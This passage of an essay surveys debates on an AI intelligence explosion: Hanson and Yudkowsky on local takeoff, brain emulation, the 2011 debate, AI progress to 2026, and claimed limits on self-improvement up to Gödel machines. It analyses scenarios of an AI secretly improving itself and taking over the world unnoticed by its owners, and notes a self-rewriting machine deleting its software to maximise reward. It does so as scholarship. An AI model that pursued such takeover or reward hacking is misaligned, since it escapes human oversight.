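| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

The figure for industry looks too short, since the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson attributed the difference to the shift from farming to industry, which he said had been gradual and was still only half complete. If another mode sped up growth as much as one of the previous three had, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought such a change was likely within the next century.

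The precision is misleading because the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's other model, which added four exponentials together, fitted the data nearly as well and gave doubling times from 18 days to four years. When he fitted both models to data from before 1900, the simpler one predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century and his preferred one 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. In his June 1998 message *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he had given a range of one month to four years.

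It also rests on very few transitions. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* presents the same history as either a series of separate modes or one continuous acceleration. Hanson tested a simple curve for continuous acceleration, which had an average error of 10 percent, against 1.7 percent for his own model, and predicted infinite output in 2004. But a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complained that almost nobody in this literature, Hanson included, had systematically measured how well the models fit.

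Yudkowsky had a different objection. He thought Hanson should plot how much intelligence went into a process against what came out, and then ask what happens when the output feeds back into the input. He found it absurd to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next great innovation was a set of drugs that each added five IQ points or an AI that rewrote its own code, thought millions of times faster than people and built things atom by atom. Hanson answered that his forecast was an average over possible next innovations, and he accepted that different innovations might bring different rates.

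In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky said he no longer knew how to pursue this disagreement. His approach could use details that Hanson's left out, but it also gave him much more freedom to choose details that suited him.

### Why first movers might gain less each time

In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson turned to whether a takeoff would be local. He argued that the early adopters of each new growth mode had gained less than those of the mode before. For example, humans displaced their nearest relatives almost entirely, while Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of western Europe.

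He suggested three causes. One was that fewer generations now passed during each doubling of the economy, so a lead of a given number of doublings gave those ahead less time to multiply. Another was that people had become better at sharing information, and could adopt a new method without being replaced by its inventors. The last was that economies had come to depend on one another over larger areas, which made it harder for a small group to displace its neighbours.

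Hanson acknowledged that the first trend could change along with generation times. A program that can copy itself in minutes would reverse it. A reader challenged the second trend, pointing out that competitors can study a plough or a steam engine, while the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server. Hanson's historical pattern therefore depends on information continuing to leak to competitors.

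### UberTool and Engelbart

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again, and Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to spend millions on several rounds of improvement, keep the best results to itself, and continue until it can enter most of the world's industries at lower cost than anyone else. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

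Loops of this kind are common, since toolmakers use tools and better tools help them make better ones. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that at most three in history had changed the world economy's growth rate for long. Yudkowsky's intuitive answer was that UberTool would need an innovation as important as animal or human brains, and that farming was too low a standard.

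Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse and foresaw unusually well where computing was going. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to increase people's intellectual abilities, with a team that would build tools and then use them to build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the results, which included hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen.

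Yet the team did not stay ahead for long. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his staff dispersed. His tools had not made them radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool seemed implausible, a small AI team that improves its program and takes over the world was any more plausible.

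Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never rewrote their users' brains. A word processor makes it easier to move paragraphs around, but it doesn't produce better ones. If typing is only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20 percent becomes 2 percent. Hanson had asked, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic*, whether modern tools really made office workers only 10 percent more productive than those in the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50 percent gain would matter little for this purpose unless it led to further gains. If a 50 percent gain leads to one of 10 percent and then one of 1 percent, the improvement soon stops.

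He added a second calculation, which supports Hanson's position more than his own. A small team gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, raising its productivity by half speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky agreed that a company in this position could not outpace the rest of the world. He thought an AI could overcome this limit if it took over more and more of the intellectual labour that the outside world had supplied.

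That is a large condition, and it makes the disagreement more precise. An AI that assists engineers resembles Engelbart's tools more than one that replaces them does. Even with replacement, the work the AI can't do limits the speedup. If it does nine tenths of a project's work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes only ten times faster.

### Minds and cities

Hanson later compared designing a mind with designing a city. New York is immensely valuable because of how it is organised, yet no one fully understands why it works. He wrote that nobody worries about a "city-ularity", in which a genius discovers a deep theory of cities, builds a vastly better one, attracts everybody's business and uses the profits to conquer the world. His reason was that good cities come from getting many details right. He thought the same was true of minds, and that their parts depended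 on one another so much that gradual change was safer than a grand redesign.

Hanson drew a related lesson from Eurisko. He agreed with Lenat that the program had been limited more by a lack of knowledge than by its architecture. Knowledge comes in many small pieces, so it is hard for one team to produce most of it in secret.

Developers can experiment on a software mind far more easily than anyone can experiment on a city. They can copy the program, change it, test both versions and discard the worse one within a day. Such quick tests reduce the need for a deep theory, but they also help every other developer who can run them.

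Yudkowsky's main counterexample was again the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which he took as evidence that a few changes in design can make vastly more knowledge accessible. Hanson gave more weight to language and culture, which let people keep and spread one another's discoveries. On his reading, humans became the most successful animal because they were the best at sharing, which makes them an odd precedent for an AI that works alone.

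### Leaks and trade

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the economics. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when earlier wins help with later ones, and shrink when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms buy inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs should have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools.

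Hanson also thought that futurists underrate specialisation when they imagine self-sufficient space colonies or a desktop machine that makes everything. Modern producers get rich by doing a few things well and buying the rest, and an AI that cut itself off would have to reproduce the work of millions of specialists. Yudkowsky replied that trade matters less to a mind that can absorb what it needs. It could read much of human knowledge for free, and it could copy itself where a company would hire. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could exchange skills easily, since each would store knowledge in its own way. Hanson expected standards to solve that problem, as they had for other technologies that began in many different forms.

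A model by Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, shows why trade need not slow an AI down. An AI's intelligence depends on software S, which it writes itself, and hardware H, which it has to buy:

I = S^α · H^β

At each moment the AI divides its effort between improving its code and earning money to buy computers. The best share for code is α/(α + β), or half when the two exponents are equal. The sum α + β acts like the growth exponent p, with the same threshold at 1.

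Suppose both exponents are 0.6. If an AI only rewrites its software and keeps the same computers, the total exponent is 0.6 and its growth slows down. If it also trades for hardware, the total is 1.2 and its growth explodes, so in this case taking part in the economy causes the explosion. This doesn't determine whether the AI leaves its rivals behind. Hoffman argues that a single winner is unlikely if developers share or license their software, since anyone could then assemble a leading AI. If they keep it secret, the best project could build up a large advantage even while buying its hardware from everybody else.

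### Brain emulation

Hanson thought the most likely route to human-level machine intelligence within a century was brain emulation, starting from a detailed scan of a real brain. He did not expect AI researchers to write a program with that level of intelligence any time soon. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he explained why emulations might start the next economic growth mode even if they were no smarter than the people whose brains were scanned.

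Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap labour meets Hanson's condition of affecting nearly everything. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands. Factories can build computers much faster than parents can raise and educate children, and the price of computing had been falling far faster than the economy grew. As the economy sped up, more money would go into better computers. This feedback loop involves the whole economy and doesn't require any mind to redesign itself. Hanson forecast that the economy would double in a week to a month, assuming that growth would speed up 60 to 250 times. That would cut the current doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months, so his forecast fits only if one starts from his model's figure of six years.

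In a guest post in the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute used Hanson's scenario to argue for a local takeoff. He pointed out that the first project to produce a working emulation would not have to sell it. It could fill its own computers with copies of its best engineers and have them make emulations cheaper and faster. Hanson himself expected large savings of this kind to come easily at first. The project might then go through several rounds of improvement before its nearest competitor had completed one.

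This is the best reply to the Engelbart example, because copied engineers can replace the labour that Engelbart had to get from outside. The strength of the reply depends on how many computers the project owns and how close its rivals are. Enough hardware for fifty copies gives a team the equivalent of a small department, and enough for a million gives it something like an industry, but few projects could buy that much without borrowing heavily and attracting attention.

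In his second post, Shulman questioned how peaceful Hanson's economy would be. If emulations earn barely enough to rent the computers they run on, a slightly more productive version can outbid an older one for its hardware. A single trained emulation can be copied overnight to fill a whole profession. Most emulations would therefore live in poverty and could expect to lose their hardware to a better version soon. Hanson assumed that law and trade would continue under these conditions. Yudkowsky thought it historically unrealistic that a huge population of fast human minds would tolerate them for more than a week.

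### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and led 45 votes to 40 before the debate. Afterwards Hanson led 33 to 32. Hanson claimed a win but added that people with contrarian views usually gain votes in such debates.

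Hanson wrote afterwards that the main issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. For one AI to take over, a team would have to find a powerful insight into the architecture of minds, and the resulting AI would have to use it to find the next one faster than all the other teams combined. It would then have to learn so quickly that within weeks it knew more than the rest of the world. The advantages of software, such as speed and easy copying, would not put it ahead, because every competitor would have them too.

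Yudkowsky thought there was plenty of evidence for such insights. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, everyone makes systematic errors of reasoning, and humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees. Hanson didn't think any of this pointed to a missing piece of architecture. Abilities might go together because brains differ in general health, for example, and a mind with limited resources has to accept some errors in return for speed.

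Hanson also guessed that an AI would need about sixty doublings of ability to go from unimportant to world-conquering in a week, or one every 2.8 hours. By comparison, his own startling forecast was that the whole economy would double every week or so. The comparison is rough, because ability and economic output are different things, and an AI might need far fewer doublings if the last few brought a decisive technology. But it shows that Yudkowsky's scenario requires much more than fast growth.

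Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a way to measure how far progress depended on a few large insights rather than many small ones, or to say in advance which past events an AI takeoff would resemble. They also had no estimate of how much of a leading AI project's progress would come from its own work. Hanson's examples showed that teams usually depend on the outside world, and Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought AI would be the exception.

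### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's later restatements

Hanson's position has changed little since then. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he described Yudkowsky as claiming that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement might become able to take over the world in a weekend. A year later, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that he still didn't get it.

The most specific new evidence came in October 2017, when Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself without seeing human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky argued that this favoured his side of the debate. He said the program became stronger when its designers discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go, and that a fairly simple architecture was enough, without DeepMind having to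 buy specialised parts from other firms.

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical models. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools, but doubted that it was the last one AGI would need, or close to the last.

AlphaGo Zero's success partly supports both sides. It is strong evidence that a good learning method can make a large stock of human knowledge unnecessary in one field. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs, and AlphaGo Zero did not improve its own learning method. DeepMind's lead in Go was also brief, because it published the method and researchers at Facebook used it to build their own superhuman program in 2018.

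In 2023, after language models had made AI risk a public subject, Hanson again listed what the local scenario requires. Someone has to give an AI the task of improving itself, and the AI has to find a method that works far better than anything its rivals have. The method must keep working over many rounds and in many fields, and the AI's owners must fail to notice or stop what is happening. Hanson thought self-improvement had usually been slower than other ways of improving software. This was a fair summary of the record up to then, including Eurisko's, but it becomes less useful once AI also does much of the ordinary research.

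### How local AI progress looks in 2026

Language models only partly match the views of Hanson and Yudkowsky. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, which supports Hanson's view that knowledge matters and that it comes from a large community. But one general architecture absorbs nearly all of it, and the developer gets most of the text without trading for it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Lenat's method of entering knowledge by hand, which Hanson had defended, played little part.

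Ideas have leaked quickly between companies. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model with freely downloadable weights and described how it had trained the model. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. At the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the lead among public models, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind.

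The leading AI companies also show the interdependence Hanson described. They buy most of their advanced chips from a supply chain they don't control, and they sell their models partly to pay for those chips, so none of them could work in isolation from the wider economy.

Public models show only part of the race, though. OpenAI said in 2025 that for several months it would not release a model with its Olympiad system's mathematical ability, and in late 2026 the leading companies still have stronger models than the ones they sell. They also use AI for a growing share of their own research. In this respect they have begun to resemble UberTool, which planned to sell a few minor products and keep its main improvements for its own developers. A rival can copy a published method or learn from a released model, but it can learn much less when the company keeps both private.

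A lag of a few months also matters more when the leader is moving faster. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader's AI makes research ten times faster before the follower's does. Six months then contain five years of progress at the old pace, so rivals that look close today could end up far apart even if the lag between them stays at six months. The follower may still catch up if the methods leak or if it soon gets the same speed-up.

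## Whether self-improvement has limits in principle, 2007–2015

Hanson accepted that machines might bring explosive growth and mainly disputed who would get it. Other critics doubted that a machine could keep improving itself at all, whether alone or by trading with others. They argued from logic, computer science and physics, so if they are right, more money or ingenuity will not overcome the limits.

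A limit in principle might rule out self-improvement, cap it, or only make each step harder. A cap is reassuring only if it is close to human ability.

### Hall's universal learner

By 2007 many AI researchers dismissed the idea of a program that could improve itself indefinitely as the "bootstrap fallacy". They had been trying to build one for half a century, and every attempt, including Eurisko, had stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether all possible learning machines would stall or only the ones people had tried.

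Hall took his main idea from the theory of computation. A pocket calculator can do only a few fixed operations, but a slightly more flexible machine is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can compute anything that any other computer can. He wondered whether learning had a similar threshold, above which a program could improve itself without limit. The ability to build an equal would not be enough for this. If people built an AI as capable as themselves, that AI could presumably build another, and the chain could go on forever at the same level.

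Hall found good reasons to doubt that such a threshold exists. Chimpanzees learn but will never create a chimp-level AI, and individual people don't improve explosively. Every learner also needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrower, so a program that learns quickly enough to be useful may be too narrow to be universal.

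Hall cited evolution as evidence against a limit, since it should have stopped advancing at single-celled life if it searched as AM did. He found the example of science most persuasive. Each scientist forgets things, grows old and gets set in their ways, but the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its theories and shows no sign of reaching an upper limit. Many of its members have the wrong bias for a given problem, but sooner or later someone has the right one. Hall reasoned that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so unlimited improvement is possible.

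The same reasoning led Hall to expect a slower takeoff. He guessed that the average person falls just short of the threshold and that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while runaway improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of scientists. In a separate argument from 2008, which Yampolskiy summarises, Hall said that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware and software than to compete with a specialist like Intel.

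Hall's threshold would therefore stop a weak AI from taking off but not a strong one. It might not even delay a strong one for long, because a laboratory with one scientist-level AI and enough computers can make a thousand copies. But the copies would share habits of thought, so they would lack the variety that Hall thought made science work. Hall was wrong about which skills would come first. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field, but programming turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

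Hall ended hopefully, arguing that if human intelligence is universal, people can in theory understand anything a machine discovers, given enough time. The Singularity Institute worried that people would not have enough time.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. It runs:

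1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters".

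For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning seem extendible, since engineers can usually improve programs and learning algorithms. Brain emulation by itself is not extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

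The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers argued that if each AI in a series can design a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount, the series eventually reaches superintelligence.

Chalmers used "defeater" narrowly, for anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems. His examples were disasters such as nuclear war, shortages of energy or money, a lack of motivation to continue, and active prevention. He thought the last two were the most likely. An advanced AI might realise that creating a successor was not in its own interest. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try it, because a foreign power might then create such systems first.

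Chalmers discussed limits in principle, which he called "structural obstacles", separately from other things that could end self-improvement. One such obstacle is that humans may already be near the highest possible intelligence, which he and Yudkowsky both thought unlikely. Another is that human designers may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He took diminishing returns more seriously than either, because they would undermine the assumption behind his third premise.

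### What the proportionality thesis requires

Good's argument is missing a premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers used as an example. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the series passes that level in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the series never gets more than about 21 percent above where it started.

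If gains shrink more slowly, with each 90 percent as large as the one before, the series levels off at about 2.65 times its starting point. At 98 percent, it levels off at about 130 times, which is above the threshold for superintelligence. If the thesis fails in this way, self-improvement has a limit, but that limit could be just above human level or far beyond it.

Chalmers therefore needed the thesis to hold only for one type of system, over enough generations. His argument also didn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It could rely on programming ability alone, if better programmers can create better programmers in turn. Programming ability would then explode, along with any other ability closely tied to it. He thought such a tie more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

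Chalmers made a brief positive case for the thesis. He observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. But Turing relied on other people's mathematics, and even a perfect example from the human range wouldn't show how hard the next improvement is for something far above it. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions with too little support, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism.

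Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries in a second article titled *The Singularity*, where he repeated a parody of Good's argument inspired by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one, and Chalmers suggested that the limits of the pupils' brains might be the reason. An AI designer can change the brain as well as the lessons, which may be enough to save Good's argument. But the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone can't show that either explosion will happen. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought his argument might largely depend on.

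### McDermott's objection

One of the commentators, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott, attacked the idea of an extendible method. His objection depends on whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example is 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Checking one choice is easy, but there are 2^n choices to try. 3-SAT is also "NP-complete", so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.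 Most computer scientists think that P differs from NP, which would mean that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

McDermott argued that if P differs from NP, no method can be extended forever. In his formal version, each round of improvement must produce a program that can solve every problem in a certain hard class in polynomial time, and the problems get larger each round. If P differs from NP, no series of programs can do this indefinitely.

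Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute replied in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P probably differs from NP, but said an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans, not a method like McDermott's. In the online discussion *anyone have any questions for david chalmers*, Muehlhauser reported that he had sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it.

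The rebuttal works because people face the same limit. Nobody can quickly solve every large 3-SAT problem, yet people have developed science and built computers. A machine could do both far better and still fail on the hardest cases of 3-SAT. At most, McDermott's premise limits one kind of ability, and humans are below that limit too.

Computational complexity could still slow an AI down. If the only way to solve a problem is to try all 2^n possibilities, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. An AI whose research consisted entirely of such problems would soon seem to stall. But the theory concerns exact answers in the worst case, and engineers are usually content with a good design for their particular case.

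Chalmers answered McDermott differently. He needed an extendible method only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, and he expected more intelligent systems to invent new methods from there. He also thought speed and numbers might be almost enough on their own. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. Even with hundreds of minds sharing the work, this would require thinking about 160 million times faster than people do. At a million times human speed, the work would take a little under three minutes. Both figures leave out the time needed to build the project's factories.

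### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P differs from NP, 3-SAT might not take exponential time, because many running times lie between n³ and 2^n. Computer scientists commonly assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes as the claim that the worst cases take exponential time. More exactly, the hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. A clever method might make c smaller, but the running time would still double each time the problem grew by a fixed number of variables.

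This supported the view that self-improvement would get stuck. If finding a better mind is like solving a huge 3-SAT problem, and no method can avoid the exponential growth in computing time, each further improvement will need many times more computing than the last.

In October 2026 two AI systems refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its model's proof on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. Here o(n) is a quantity that shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. The algorithm Anthropic's model found also counts the choices of values that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. The proof has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean.

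P versus NP remains open, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. For a problem with 10,000 variables, a method that needs n³ steps would take a trillion steps, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes. A method that needs 2^n steps would take a number of steps with 3,011 digits. A method that needs 2^√n steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it would still take about 10^30 steps here, and for large enough problems it would be slower than any polynomial method. Refuting the hypothesis therefore does not disprove McDermott's premise.

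OpenAI's algorithm also does nothing for present-day searches. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate that a problem must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list) before the algorithm beats trying every possibility. That is far too many to fit in any computer's memory.

The argument from theory has changed because, as Szeider notes, every result that used the hypothesis to show that a problem must be slow to solve now starts from a false assumption. A sceptic can still point out that today's search methods often need exponentially more computing for each further gain, but a self-improving AI would be trying to find better methods. The refutation also shows that AI can now find algorithms that many experts had assumed were impossible, although this particular algorithm doesn't make the AI that found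 it any better at research.

### A speed explosion without an intelligence explosion

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter thought that some sort of explosion might well happen this century. But in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he distinguished a speed explosion, in which computing power grows extremely fast, from an intelligence explosion, in which minds become far more intelligent than ours.

He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside can record events in the simulation and replay them in slow motion until they fall too far behind. Neither group sees anyone become more intelligent. If the extra computing power is used to add more minds instead, each individual stays as limited as before, although a larger society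 may invent things faster.

Speeding up only the minds gives them more time to think about each thing they observe, which should lead to better decisions. Hutter suspected that this has a limit too, because even unlimited thought can extract only so much from limited information. He also thought it implausible that a society with fixed computing power could have an intelligence explosion just by improving its algorithms. That contradicts Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that makes most of its progress by rewriting its own code, but Hutter did not estimate how much algorithms could improve.

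The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar point in 2016 when he argued that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats the example. This is a fair objection to treating speed as intelligence, but a mind that starts at human level has much more to gain from speed than a dog does. Hall estimated that a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could read a book in one second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. People couldn't keep up with it, but they might be able to understand its plans afterwards.

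### The highest possible intelligence

Hutter also took seriously the idea that intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had turned this definition into a score between 0 and 1. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, gets the highest score because it makes the best possible decisions, but no real computer can run it. Other agents can only approach its score.

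Hutter illustrated the idea with games. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't become more intelligent at the game, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but it takes far too much computing to carry out, so players can improve for a very long time without reaching it.

Whether an AI's progress looks explosive depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. Its gains shrink on this scale, but if each score I is converted to 1/(1 − I), the program goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter thought the first scale better matched what people mean by intelligence. But he added that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage could decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race.

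The maximum therefore limits self-improvement but doesn't show how far above humans that limit is. Hutter doubted that humans are close to it but said he couldn't rule it out. Programs have far surpassed the best human players in chess and Go, which is some evidence that we are not close. This evidence may not carry over to science or politics, where much of the relevant information is missing and the results of each action take time to appear.

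### Yampolskiy's catalogue

In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy collected a much longer list of possible limits, beginning with physics. The speed of light, quantum effects and the supply of energy and matter all restrict what a computer can do. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits per second. The estimates that Hutter cites for the human brain, which weighs a little over a kilogram, are 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. Bits and operations are not quite the same unit, but the gap is more than 30 powers of ten, or over a hundred doublings. Engineering problems such as heat would stop progress long before Bremermann's limit, but nothing in the physics sets a limit near the speed of the human brain.

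The table covers the main limits that come from logic and software.

| Proposed limit | Effect on self-improvement | Is the cap near human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems, such as the game of checkers, have a perfect solution | Caps ability at those problems | In simple games, yes |
| No program can solve certain problems | Caps ability at those problems | No known human method solves them either |
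| No test can tell, for every possible program, whether it is intelligent | Rules out a perfect test; slows the search for better designs | No, because designers can test the programs they actually build |
| A change that improves one skill may harm another | Slows progress | It sets no cap |
| Small bugs build up from one version to the next | Slows progress, and could ruin a system | Unknown |
| A system may be too complex to understand itself | Could stop it from redesigning itself as a whole | Possibly |

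Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments are meant to rule out self-improvement completely. In one, he supposes that a program can't solve some problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of how the program found the solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This equates what a program can do now with what it could eventually do. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn Russian, because anyone able to learn it would already speak it.

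Matt Mahoney proved that over n rounds of self-improvement, a program's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description that would reproduce it, can grow by no more than about log n bits. This is because the first version and the number of rounds are enough to reconstruct any later version. After a million rounds, that number adds only about 20 bits to the description. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a program would gain very little knowledge in practice. But a short description can produce a great deal of skill. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play from those rules and a learning method. Mahoney's proof also covers only a program that receives nothing from outside, while a real AI can read, run experiments and collect data.

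The last limit in the table is harder to dismiss because it could be close to human intelligence. Yampolskiy observed that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that people have not worked out how their own genes produce intelligence. If a mind's complexity grows faster than its ability to understand complex things, an AI might even lose its understanding of itself as it improved. However, Chalmers pointed out, in reply to another commentator, that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence without complete self-knowledge. AI companies have since trained very capable models whose inner workings they only partly understand. An AI could improve its successors in the same way, though it would then be less able to predict what they would do.

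Yampolskiy concluded that we are probably very far from the upper bounds, and that an AI approaching them would look superintelligent to us. His list also includes Löb's theorem, a result in logic that restricts what a system can prove about the soundness of its own reasoning. The theorem bears more on whether an AI can trust its successor than on how capable that successor can be.

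## Whether a system can keep its goals while rewriting itself, 2003–2025

The Singularity Institute had argued informally that a self-improving AI would want to keep its goals. But the AI would also have to check that each new version would pursue those goals, even though the new version might be more intelligent than the one checking it. The obvious way to be sure is to require a proof before every rewrite. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed a program that does this, but the Institute's researchers found that a basic result in logic is an obstacle to this approach.

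### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the world, using any ordinary learning method. Another part, the proof searcher, tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs about them. The machine switches to new code when it finds a proof that

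utility of switching now > utility of continuing with the old code.

Utility here means the expected value of whatever the designers want the machine to maximise, such as its total lifetime reward. The new code may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine can prove such statements only from axioms, which it takes for granted. Schmidhuber's axioms describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
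- the machine's own initial code
- what each computation and action costs, and which inputs count as reward
- how the environment can respond to the machine's actions
- arithmetic and probability
- the utility function

If the axioms contain no contradiction, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now is better than waiting for another. This is because continuing with the old code includes continuing to search. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up tomorrow, the value of waiting would reflect that, and the machine could not prove that it should switch today. Schmidhuber gave a similar answer when asked what would stop a later rewrite from doing damage. The machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking into account all the changes that follow from it.

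The machine can change its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. This rule is a formal version of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to murder people, and it protects bad goals as well as good ones. Schmidhuber noted that if the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly stimulating its own pleasure centre, it may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, so that it can stimulate the pleasure centre faster.

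The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. If they misdescribe the environment, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. And designers would have to write the goal as a formula, which nobody knows how to do for a goal like "be good for people".

The search makes the machine impractical. It tests short programs that generate proofs, and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose these programs use ten different instructions, and the shortest one that finds a useful proof is twenty instructions long and takes a second to run. Its share of the time is one part in 10^20, so the search could take about three trillion years. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but it needs a proof for that as well. Yampolskiy considers the approach computationally infeasible.

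### Löb's theorem

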